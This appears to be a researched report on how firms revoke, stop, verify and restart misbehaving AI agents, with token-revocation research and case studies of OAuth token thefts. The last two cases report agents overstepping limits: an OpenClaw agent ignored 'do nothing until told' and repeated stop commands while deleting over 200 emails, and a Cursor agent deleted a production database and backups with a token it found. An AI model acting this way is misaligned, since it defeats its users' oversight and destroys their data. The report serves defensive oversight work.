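The tested releases of LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so the surrounding program imposed one. The differences between frameworks suggest that developers could avoid some of these problems. But whether a cancellation worked also depended on technical details of the tool and the programming language, which someone pressing a stop button wouldn't normally know.

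Khan tested minimal programs without a language model, because the fault lies in how the framework handles a stop. The tests show that late actions can happen, but don't measure how often they happen in real use. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, two of which involved cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent didn't stop. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to the end after a cancellation or timeout. Khan treats the 13 reports as a lower bound and doesn't calculate a rate from them.

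The damage from a late action is limited to whatever was in progress at the time. For the sales assistant, that would usually be one email or one changed deal, but it could be the upload of an import with 3,000 changes. The assistant would need over four hours to make that many changes at its usual 12 a minute.

#### An external gate for every effect

Khan's remedy is a program called SoundGate, which runs outside the agent's framework. A tool needs the gate's permission before it sends an email or changes a record. Once an operator cancels a run, the gate rejects all later requests from that run and drops any awaiting approval. The framework may still fail to stop the tool's code, but the code can't get permission to act.

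In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure he had measured in the six frameworks. It also let legitimate actions through and added about a millisecond to each write in a customer-service benchmark.

This works only if every effect passes through the gate. A developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a way around it. Khan's stronger version uses the operating system to block the tools' network traffic to anything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error and somebody notices. A separate test is needed to check whether a particular firm's gate refuses a stopped agent.

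The study excluded hosted agent platforms because Khan couldn't inspect their software. The results therefore don't show whether an agent on Agentforce or Copilot Studio has the same faults. A customer can't install SoundGate inside either service, but the operator of an outside agent such as the sales assistant could install it.

The gate also can't cancel requests it has already let through. If it allowed the assistant to schedule 400 emails on Monday afternoon, cancelling the run that evening wouldn't stop the mailing service from sending them on Tuesday. Someone would have to delete them there, or the service would need its own fence.

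### Revocation along a chain of agents

An agent that hands part of its task to another agent must also pass on some of its authority. It can exchange its own token with the token issuer for a new one with narrower permissions, and IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* defines a standard way to do this. The issuer takes part in each exchange, so it can record which tokens came from which. South notes that this makes revocation simpler but adds a delay.

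Some newer token formats let an agent create the narrower token without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but the issuer has no record of the new token, and the receiving agent can create more tokens from it. If each agent delegates to three others and the chain is three steps deep, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 derived tokens. An administrator who revokes the first token may have no list of the other 39. South describes revocation in such chains as "largely unsolved".

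The receiving platform can restore some control by checking each link up the chain before it accepts a token. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), an administrator can then cut off any branch, but the delay grows with the depth of the chain. If each link took 50 milliseconds to check, a four-link chain would add 200 milliseconds to every request.

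Another option is to limit how many operations a token allows. South recommends this for fast agents because it caps the damage even when revocation is late. At 8 emails a minute, the sales assistant can send 480 emails before a one-hour token expires, but a 50-email limit would stop it after about six minutes. All the derived tokens need to share one count, because if each of the 39 had its own limit of 50, together they could send 1,950 emails.

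#### Why cutting the whole chain can be wrong

Revoking an agent and everything below it is simple, but it can disrupt other agents' work because agents often share helpers. Suppose the sales assistant and a support assistant both delegate work to a translation agent, which delegates to a formatting agent. If the team withdraws the sales assistant's delegation and cuts everything below it, the support department loses its translations too.

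*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation and also describes the opposite error. If the formatting agent belongs to another company, a revocation that covers only the firm's own systems will miss it, even when the agent has no other source of authority.

Their rule for choosing which agents to revoke is:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of delegations, and e is the delegation that the team withdraws. The set reach(G) contains every agent with at least one valid chain of delegations from an original source of authority. The backslash means "without". So T(e) contains the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none afterwards.

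In the example, T(e) is empty because the translation agent still has a valid delegation from the support assistant. If the team also withdraws that delegation, both the translation agent and the formatting agent lose their authority. The team has to calculate the two withdrawals together. Each one separately gives an empty set, so a system that combined the two results would revoke nobody.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on recorded runs of LangGraph workflows, using 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which included an agent with more than one source of authority. Over 20 repetitions of each combination, cutting everything below a withdrawn delegation wrongly stopped a shared agent in 320 cases, and their rule preserved the agent in all of them. Because the count includes repetitions, it overstates the strength of the evidence. The study also doesn't show how often real firms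 share agents in this way.

The rule also needs an up-to-date map of delegations, possibly across several companies. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists state coordination as one of the main dependencies of methods based on such maps. VERA doesn't deliver the revocation to each platform. It also assumes that one valid delegation is enough, so an agent that needs approval from two departments would require a different rule.

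Precise revocation may be the wrong goal during an attack, because the translation agent could keep its authority from the support assistant and still be working on a malicious text that the sales assistant sent it an hour ago. Zhu and Wang let the shared agent continue each remaining task only if another valid permission covers it, and they require the platform to record the switch to that permission. Without such a record, a team that suspects an attack should probably stop the translation agent for an hour and accept the complaints from support. That disruption is harder to justify if the sales assistant merely misread an instruction.

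### What survives at the sales assistant's firm

Imagine that the team revokes the sales assistant's access at 4 p.m. on Monday and then works through the six routes. It might find the following:

| Route | Finding | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted request | An import has 1,800 of its 3,000 changes left to make | Not quiescent | Abort the import |
| Scheduled emails | 400 emails are due at 8 a.m. | Not quiescent | Delete them |
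| Webhook | The CRM still sends new leads to the assistant's operator | Not quiescent | Delete the webhook |
| Sub-agent | A pricing agent may hold a token, and its vendor hasn't replied | Indeterminate | Block the pricing agent in the CRM |
| Other platform | The accounting system can't list pending invoices | Indeterminate | Suspend the CRM's connection to it |
| Creator's workflow | A reminder flow uses the sales manager's mailbox | Not quiescent | Turn off the flow |

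The nightly job runs at 2 a.m. from a scheduler that belongs to the assistant's operator, and what happens then depends on the credential it uses. If the job requests a new token under the assistant's identity, Entra rejects the request and the job fails. If the operator gave it a separate API key for the CRM, it will run as usual. The job might instead only put a list of deals in a queue for another agent, which would then change them under its own valid identity.

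The team may not know which of these is true at 4 p.m., so it should have the operator pause the job in the scheduler and look up the credential afterwards. Pausing prevents only future runs, so the team also has to check whether Sunday night's run left work in a queue.

The team should work in order of deadline. Someone should abort the import first, because it is already changing records and, at 60 changes a minute, would finish in half an hour. The webhook and the flow come next, since either could act at any moment, along with the blocks on the pricing agent and the accounting connection. The team then has until 2 a.m. to stop the nightly job and until 8 a.m. to stop the emails, so someone needs to write down both times and be at work to meet them.

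## Confirming that the agent has stopped and restoring service

By Monday evening, Entra might show the sales assistant's identity as disabled, the CRM might have accepted a request to revoke its tokens, and the operator might have reported that its run has ended. Each of these reports covers only one step in one system. The firm's team still has to find out whether the assistant can change anything, and then decide what to undo and whether to bring the assistant back.

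### Why a success message is weak evidence

Some success messages mean only that revocation has begun. Under the IETF's draft for Global Token Revocation, a platform can return a success code without revoking any access tokens, because the draft requires it to revoke only refresh tokens. The draft allows the platform to send a second notice when it has finished, but doesn't require one. The draft expired in August 2026, so a customer who wants this notice has to negotiate it with each vendor.

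Other messages don't distinguish a success from a mistake. Under RFC 7009, for example, a server returns the success code, 200, even for a mistyped token. Comet's *OAuth Token Revocation Endpoint* describes an endpoint that always returns 200, and Broadcom's *Revoke endpoint in OTK returns a HTTP 200 on invalid token* explains the same behaviour to customers who expected an error. A 503 code is more informative, because Lodderstedt and colleagues specify that a client receiving it must assume the token still exists.

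A confirmation message can also be accurate but cover only part of the system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

### The six stages of a revocation

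*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. In the paper's design, a *receiver* passes revocation notices to several gateways, which check the agent's calls. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the agent's permissions, so it continues to allow calls until it gets the notice.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
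|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The notice may never leave the issuer |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice | The notice may not arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may fail to store it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | The gateways may not get it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt | A call may take effect despite the block |
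| C5 | No forbidden call has taken effect through any gateway during a set period | The agent may use a gateway that nobody listed, or act after the period ends |

A revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. The stages in between show progress but don't establish completion. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 even if every gateway installs the block in one case, while in the other a gateway never gets the notice and lets a call through. Someone who sees only those records can't tell the two cases apart, so they can't conclude that either revocation is complete.

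### What happened when a receiver couldn't pass on the notice

Liu and colleagues built this system on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and two were receivers that each served four gateways. The rest included Keycloak, an open-source identity server that issued the revocations, and two services where the test calls created a file or added a row to a database.

The experiment had 30 blocks. In each block, the researchers revoked a permission and then made 225 calls that relied on it. They did this with normal delivery, with a fault, and after repairing the fault. The fault was a firewall rule that stopped one receiver from contacting its four gateways but left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so it reached C3.

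| Condition | Calls that took effect in each block | Total over 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |
| One receiver cut off from its gateways | 112 of 225 | 3,360 of 6,750 |
| After the repair | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |

The researchers counted effects by examining the files and the database instead of relying on the gateways' replies. A second run on new machines gave identical totals.

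The researchers spread the calls evenly over the eight gateways, and the four that lost contact handled 112 of them, so that number depends on the layout of the test. If the fault had affected only one gateway, about 28 calls would have taken effect. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often such faults happen on real platforms, even with 30 repetitions. It does show that an agent can keep half its access while the issuer and both receivers report success.

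A fixed list of calls can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent from MCPMark, a set of benchmark tasks for agents that use tools. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers let it make one call, revoked its permission, and then let it continue. They ran each of ten tasks twice per condition.

When the notice reached the gateways normally, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused all of them. When the notice didn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed a file or a database. The agent made fewer calls in the first case partly because an agent soon gives up when its calls keep being refused. It completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, so a more capable agent might have done more or less damage.

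In three of the normal runs and two of the faulty ones, the agent stopped by itself before making another call. Someone watching those five runs would have seen no activity, whether or not the revocation had worked.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitoring program that checks all six stages, and compared it with simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as completion wrongly passed the other seven, and a rule that accepted C4 wrongly passed five. The program made no mistakes, but the researchers had designed the cases to test it, so the result confirms its logic more than its value in practice.

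### How a customer can check

A SaaS customer can't inspect the vendor's gateways or collect their receipts, so it usually can't confirm C4. It can look for evidence of C5:

1. Make a harmless call with the revoked credential, such as reading a test record.
2. Watch every connected platform for longer than its log delay.
3. Search for tokens, credentials and agent identities that appeared after the trouble began.
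4. Write down what remains unknown and who will find out.

A failed test call is evidence of revocation only if the same call worked before the revocation and the token hasn't expired, because a platform refuses expired tokens anyway. The error should also be about the token, since a "record not found" or "too many requests" error doesn't show that the platform has revoked anything. The security team rarely holds the agent's token, so it may have to ask the operator to make the call. The operator should then try the refresh token too.

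A single refused call is weak evidence that the agent has stopped, because the revocation may not have reached all of the platform's servers. Suppose one server in eight has not received it and the platform sends each call to a random server. Then 20 calls in a row would all be refused about 7 per cent of the time ((7/8)^20), and the team would need 35 calls to bring that below 1 per cent. If the platform always sends the same caller to the same server, extra calls from that caller test only that server.

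The team also has to decide when to start watching for activity. If it ordered the stop at 4 p.m., the assistant's last CRM token might work until 5 p.m., and the CRM's log might be five minutes late. Actions that appeared in the log before 5:05 p.m. would show only that the token had not yet expired. The team should therefore watch for activity from 5:05 p.m. until past the time of the next scheduled job.

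An empty log can also mean that logging has failed, so the team should check the CRM records and sent mail directly. If the platform logs refused calls, the team can also use the test call to check that logging works, because the refusal should appear in the log after the usual delay.

#### Looking for new access

According to Microsoft, an administrator can filter Entra's sign-in log for agents. If the assistant signs in successfully after the stop order, the block failed or someone has lifted it. A thief might instead have added a credential to the assistant's blueprint, which Datadog says to look for in the audit log as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management".

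The audit log records a new agent identity as "add service principal", and the agentType field distinguishes it from an ordinary application. A search for new agents should include ordinary applications too, because some Microsoft products may use them when agent identities are unavailable.

If an outside vendor holds the blueprint's credentials, the customer's sign-in log can show what type of credential the blueprint has used, but not whether an attacker holds an extra one that hasn't been used yet. The customer has to ask the vendor to check for that.

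#### Recording what remains unknown

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the team's record might look like this:

| Where | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | 40 test calls refused, and no new mail since 4:05 p.m. on Monday | No activity found up to 9 a.m. |
| CRM | 40 test calls refused, and no new changes since 5 p.m. on Monday | No activity found up to 9 a.m. |
| Pricing agent | Its vendor hasn't replied | Unknown, so the CRM keeps blocking it |
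| Accounting system | It can't list pending invoices | Unknown, so the connection stays suspended |

Writing "no activity found up to 9 a.m." is better than writing "stopped" because the next shift can see what the team checked and when. If a change made at 6 p.m. on Monday turns up later, the team should record that the revocation failed, even if the platform has since confirmed it. In Liu and colleagues' monitoring program, a late receipt also doesn't erase a violation.

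### Undoing what the agent did

In the earlier estimate with an hour's delay at the CRM, the assistant changed 900 records and sent 160 emails before it lost access. The team needs a list of these actions, starting from the first wrong one rather than the first alert, and can build it from the activity logs, the CRM's history of field values and the sent mail.

Few agent systems can roll back changes for the team. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to do so, and even fewer included a way to reverse effects on outside systems.

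Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | Can the firm undo it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to undo | The assistant read a contact's details |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | It changed a closing date, and the CRM kept the old one |
| R2 | Nearly, at a limited and known cost | It ordered a product sample that the firm can cancel for a small fee |
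| R3 | Only with a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | It removed a colleague's access to a folder |
| R4 | No | It emailed a customer the wrong price |

The earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody has a full record of it, the person restoring it has permission to write it back, and nobody outside the firm has seen or acted on the change. A log entry that shows only "update" and a record number is not a full record.

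These classes depend on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, his ratings matched the project's draft ratings for only 75. One source of disagreement was whether to count the notifications a change might send to other people.

#### Keeping colleagues' later work

Restoring a backup from just before the incident can also erase legitimate work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the saved copy. The colleague's edit disappeared in all eight tests. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line.

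They also tried reversing a database change only if nobody had edited the row since. This restored the old value when a colleague had edited a different row, and kept the colleague's value when the colleague had edited the same row. The tests were small and did not cover two people editing at once, but the method suits a CRM well.

For the sales assistant, a script could check each deal and restore the old discount only if the deal still shows the one the assistant set. If salespeople have since corrected 60 of the 900 deals, the script would restore 840 and list the other 60 for a person to check. Checking those 60 would take three hours at three minutes each.

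The script should start with the latest change and work backwards, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) does with an agent's logged tool calls. Suppose the assistant raised one discount from 0 to 10 per cent and then to 90. The script would change 90 to 10 and then 10 to 0. If it started with the earlier change, the current discount would be 90 rather than the 10 which that change had set, so the script would skip the deal.

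Other agents may have used the wrong values in the meantime. If the pricing agent calculated 200 quotes from the assistant's discounts, the team has to correct those quotes as well. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with the actions of others.

#### Correcting the emails

The firm can't take back an email, but it can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as "compensatable" for this reason, while Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4. If the email quoted the wrong price, much depends on whether the correction arrives before the customer accepts the offer.

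According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority at common law, but a firm that has presented the agent as authorised can remain bound to a customer who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard about the revocation. A customer who accepts the assistant's 90 per cent discount on Tuesday morning might therefore have a claim. For this reason, the team should send the corrections before it repairs the CRM, since the internal records can wait a few hours.

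### Switching the agent back on

The firm should first find out why the assistant went wrong. If the cause was an instruction planted in an email, new credentials alone won't help, because the instruction may still be in the assistant's memory or in the mailbox it reads. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that recovery may require restoring a snapshot of an agent's memory as well as its earlier configuration. The team should restore a snapshot taken before the assistant read the email, and delete the email.

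The agent should then get new credentials. Datadog recommends certificates or federated credentials (which let the agent prove its identity through another trusted service) over secrets, because secrets easily end up in code and configuration files.

The new credentials should also have narrower permissions. Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends reviewing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it, according to IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*. The same review can show which permissions the sales assistant doesn't use, although a 60-day review may miss a permission it needs only at the end of each quarter.

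Datadog found in July 2026 that a firm could still give an agent identity permission to change any user's sign-in methods. If a misused agent had this permission, the team should check whether it changed anyone's sign-in methods, because an attacker could use those accounts to get back in.

#### Who decides

The firm should separate the decision to restart an agent from the technical ability to do it. For the sales assistant, the head of security could confirm that the cause is gone, and the head of sales could accept the remaining risk. An administrator would re-enable the identity only after both had agreed in writing. The operator shouldn't decide alone, because it wants its product running again and wouldn't have to deal with the consequences of another 160 wrong emails.

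A rule like this fails if too many people can turn the agent back on. A firm can shut off Security Copilot by deleting its computing capacity, but Microsoft lists eight administrator roles whose holders can restart it by creating more. Some of these people, such as the billing administrator, may not know about the incident. The team should find out in advance who holds these roles and tell them when it stops the agent.

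If an administrator confirmed in Entra that the agent was compromised, Microsoft's system rates it as high-risk. A policy that blocks high-risk agents will probably keep blocking it, even after a restart, until someone clears the rating.

The assistant could return in stages. It might only read records and suggest changes on the first day, edit deals but send no email for the next week, and then send up to 50 emails a day. Salespeople would do the remaining work by hand, so the firm should make sure they still know how.

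### Practising the stop

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has no access and is doing nothing. The drill should include agents that work together, because testing only one can miss what the others do.

A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an incident, takes less effort than a live test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends holding these exercises regularly to reduce the time it takes to contain an incident. They can reveal that nobody knows the Salesforce administrator's phone number. But the firm can only measure how long Salesforce accepts a revoked token by testing with a live agent and harmless records.

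In a live drill, a test agent with the same connections as the sales assistant could add 1 to a number in a test record every five seconds. It should also have a helper agent and a job scheduled for later that day. The organiser starts the agent without telling the team exactly when, and records these times for each platform:

| Event | Example | What the time since the previous event measures |
|---|---|---|
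| The agent makes its first change | 10:00 | |
| The change appears in the team's records | 10:05 | Log delay |
| Someone orders the stop | 10:15 | Decision time |
| An administrator blocks the agent | 10:25 | Time to reach the right person |
| The agent makes its last successful change | 11:10 | Time the platform takes to refuse the agent |
| The team confirms the stop | 11:45 | Confirmation time |
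| The team finishes reversing the changes | 2:30 p.m. | Repair time |
| The agent returns to service | 4:00 p.m. | Time to approve and restart |

At 12 changes a minute, this agent would make 840 changes, including 120 in the ten minutes spent finding an administrator and 540 in the 45 minutes after the block. This firm would therefore gain more from shortening token lifetimes than from improving the phone list it uses to reach administrators.

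The organiser can make later drills harder by holding one at night or pretending that the usual administrator is on holiday. In at least one drill, the organiser should secretly leave the agent connected to one platform while the others report success, much as Liu and colleagues did with their receiver. If the team declares the agent stopped while the number in the test record is still rising, its confirmation procedure needs improving. The firm should repeat the drill whenever it connects the agent to a new platform or a vendor changes how it handles tokens.

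## Incidents in which access was cut after the damage began

This section covers five incidents. In three, attackers used stolen tokens for connections between a vendor's software and its customers' accounts on other platforms. In the other two, an agent did the damage itself. Outsiders have to rely on notices that companies publish while still investigating, and many of these give only a date, whereas the organiser of a drill can record every time to the minute. The dates are still precise enough to show whether faster revocation would have made much difference.

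### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on firms' websites. Firms can connect it to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other platforms. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens for these connections to copy data from firms' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the attack may have affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

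The attackers copied the chat agent's tokens and used them to send their own requests, so ending the agent's run wouldn't have stopped them. The agent didn't misbehave, and nobody tricked it.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates of the misuse. Most of the other dates come from the company's notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center* and from Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025).

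| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers get into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and explore its systems |
| Not published | They get into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and take customers' tokens |
| 8 August | First known misuse at Salesforce |
| 9 August | They read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last known misuse at Salesforce |
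| 20 August | Salesloft detects a problem and, with Salesforce, revokes Drift's access and refresh tokens |
| 28 August | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift at 04:09 UTC, and to all other Salesloft products later that day. Google announces that the attackers also stole email tokens |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's other products |
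| 16 September | Drift comes back online |
| 30 September | The security firm Mandiant ends its investigation, having found no ongoing compromise |

The attackers had 12 days between the first known misuse and the revocation, and almost all of that time passed before anyone noticed. Cybersecurity Help's *Salesforce customers targeted in data theft campaign via compromised Drift integration* dates Salesloft's first notice, which announced both the detection and the revocation, to 20 August. The last known misuse at Salesforce was two days earlier, so an instant kill switch would not have prevented any of the known misuse there.

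A firm could have noticed the theft on the first day, without reading the content of any request, by comparing its Salesforce logs with Drift's list of network addresses. Drift's servers connect to other platforms from a known set of addresses, and Salesloft later told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. The attackers used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. One of their programs connected under the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

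Revoking the tokens also didn't end the danger. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers counted records of several types, exported large numbers of them, and searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Nobody can use a revoked Drift token to read more records, but if an employee once pasted an Amazon key into a support case, that key keeps working until somebody replaces it.

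#### What the first revocation missed

Salesloft wrongly said in its first notice that the problem affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google confirmed on 28 August that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them 19 days earlier. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection to Google Workspace.

Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts. Nobody had notified Elastic that it was affected. It investigated because it knew it was a Drift customer. This is a good reason for companies to keep a list of connected applications.

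Some customers had connected Drift to other platforms with API keys, which they had to revoke themselves. Salesloft asked them to do this in an undated notice that mentions Mandiant, which Salesloft hired on 26 or 28 August (its notices give different dates). These customers therefore got the advice at least six days after the first revocation.

The first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Reconnecting gave Drift new tokens before anyone had established how the attackers got the old ones. Salesloft saw no sign of continuing misuse at the time, but Mandiant's final summary dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Salesforce reduced the risk on 28 August by refusing all connections from Drift.

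Salesforce's decision to cut off Salesloft's other products caused more disruption. For ten days, their users couldn't import records from Salesforce, and changes in one system didn't reach the other. Salesloft then had to help customers reconcile the two sets of data before they could restart the connection. Salesloft had found no misuse in these products, but Salesforce's caution was reasonable, because Mandiant had not yet verified that they were separate from Drift.

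#### Why the stolen token failed at Okta

Okta was also a Drift customer. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta found the attempts in its logs after learning of the breach, so the restriction had worked before anyone at Okta knew about the theft.

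Okta is describing its own success, but its account is probably reliable because the company found that the attempts matched the signs of attack that Google published.

A restriction on addresses can't replace revocation, however, because it wouldn't stop an attacker who sent requests through Drift's own servers, or an agent that went wrong while running from its usual address. Okta points out that many SaaS vendors don't offer the restriction. It also recommends DPoP, an extension to OAuth that ties a token to the software that requested it. The software has to prove that it holds a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

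#### What is still unknown about the breach

When CyberScoop reported on Mandiant's first findings, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or how they got from there to the tokens. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that Okta didn't know how the attackers had obtained its token either. Another customer's security chief said that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others.

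Salesloft wrote that it had detected a problem in Drift, while Salesforce credited its own security teams with detecting unusual activity. Neither notice describes the specific signs of the attack, so other firms can't tell whether they would have noticed them sooner.

### Gainsight and Klue

Attackers used stolen tokens again three months later, this time for connections between Salesforce and Gainsight, whose software helps firms manage relations with existing customers. Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, gives these dates for 2025:

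- **22 October:** The attackers test about 250 tokens to find out which still work.
- **16 to 19 November:** They use working tokens to access customers' Salesforce accounts.
- **19 November:** Salesforce detects the activity and revokes all active tokens for the Gainsight connection.
- **20 November:** Somebody claiming to be the attacker emails Mandiant a file of 285 tokens.

As with Drift, the tokens were revoked on the day of detection. The attackers had three days of access before that, and a faster revocation could have shortened that by only part of a day. If anyone had noticed the bulk test in October, they would have had 25 days to revoke the tokens before the main misuse began.

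FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told its members to search their Gainsight records for several program names, including "Multi-Org-Fetcher", a name from the Drift breach that Google had published in August. An alert for that name might have caught the October test, if the attackers used the same program then.

Even after the incident, a customer could easily have missed the test. FINRA recommended checking records from 23 October, the day after the test, although a time zone difference might explain that. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (Krempges, 2025), a Gainsight post from the first days of the response, recommended reviewing the last four weeks, which on 21 November meant starting on 24 October.

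#### Tokens that lasted for years

The 285 tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023. Parameswaran explains that such tokens could stay valid indefinitely unless somebody revoked or replaced them. If the 2017 token had expired after a year, it would have been useless to the attackers by the end of 2018. Expiry would have helped here more than any kill switch, because a team can't know to revoke a stolen token until it learns of the theft.

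Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours and lets each refresh token work only once. It also restricts them to trusted network addresses, as Okta had done. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta was a Gainsight customer and was again unharmed.

Nobody has established where the tokens came from. Gainsight keeps logs for one year, and Mandiant found no evidence in them of how the tokens got out. Okta describes the incident as a compromise of Gainsight, while Parameswaran says the tokens may have come from outside Gainsight's systems. Gainsight sensibly decided to act as if the tokens had leaked from its own systems, since assuming otherwise could have left a weakness in place.

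#### The disruption after the revocation

Salesforce first identified three affected customers and gave Gainsight a longer list two days later. A firm missing from the first list couldn't assume it was unaffected.

Cutting the connection also broke things that seemed unrelated to it. Krempges reports that some of Gainsight's automated rules failed even though they didn't use Salesforce data, and that Gainsight had to issue a fix. Other rules shut off automatically after five failures in a row. Employees who normally signed in to Gainsight through Salesforce couldn't get in until an administrator enabled a direct login. HubSpot, Zendesk and Gong also disabled their own Gainsight connections as a precaution.

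#### Klue in June 2026

Klue makes software that collects information about a firm's competitors. Attackers got into its systems with a compromised service account and stole tokens for at least nine platforms, including Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*. Salesforce told OneTrust, an affected customer, that the misuse took place on 11 and 12 June.

Klue detected the attack on 12 June. VPNCentral's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse* reports that Klue's response included revoking tokens and disabling connections. Five days later, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) announced that Salesforce had disabled the Klue app for all customers. If Klue had already revoked every stolen token, disabling the app was only a precaution, but it meant customers no longer had to trust that Klue had done so.

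Detection came within about a day, much faster than in the Drift case, but by then the attackers had taken enough data to start an extortion campaign. Revoking access can stop further copying but can't recover data already taken.

### An OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without asking, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

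Yue noticed quickly because she was watching. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote on 23 February, in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*. The agent was running on the Mac mini, and she stopped the agent there.

Yue blames *compaction*, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software shortens the older parts of a long conversation. The larger inbox produced more text, and the shortened version may have left out her instruction to wait.

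This could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after being told to stop, since those orders were recent. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model until the model had finished what it was doing. An order typed into a chat works only if the software delivers it and the model follows it, but ending the process depends on neither.

A faster stop would clearly have helped here, because most of the delay came after Yue had decided to stop the agent, while she tried to do it from her phone and then went to the computer. A way to end the process remotely could have saved many of the emails. Removing the agent's access in her mail account's settings might also have worked, depending on how it had signed in. Yue couldn't stop the agent in time even though she didn't have to find an administrator or persuade a vendor, as a firm might.

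The evidence is one person's account, supported by screenshots of the orders the agent ignored. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, which is more cautious wording than in the news reports. Yue's post also doesn't give the times of the first deletion or the final stop, so it can't be used to work out how many emails she lost with each minute of delay.

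### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

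The agent was doing a routine task when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the agent. When Crane's company asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour.

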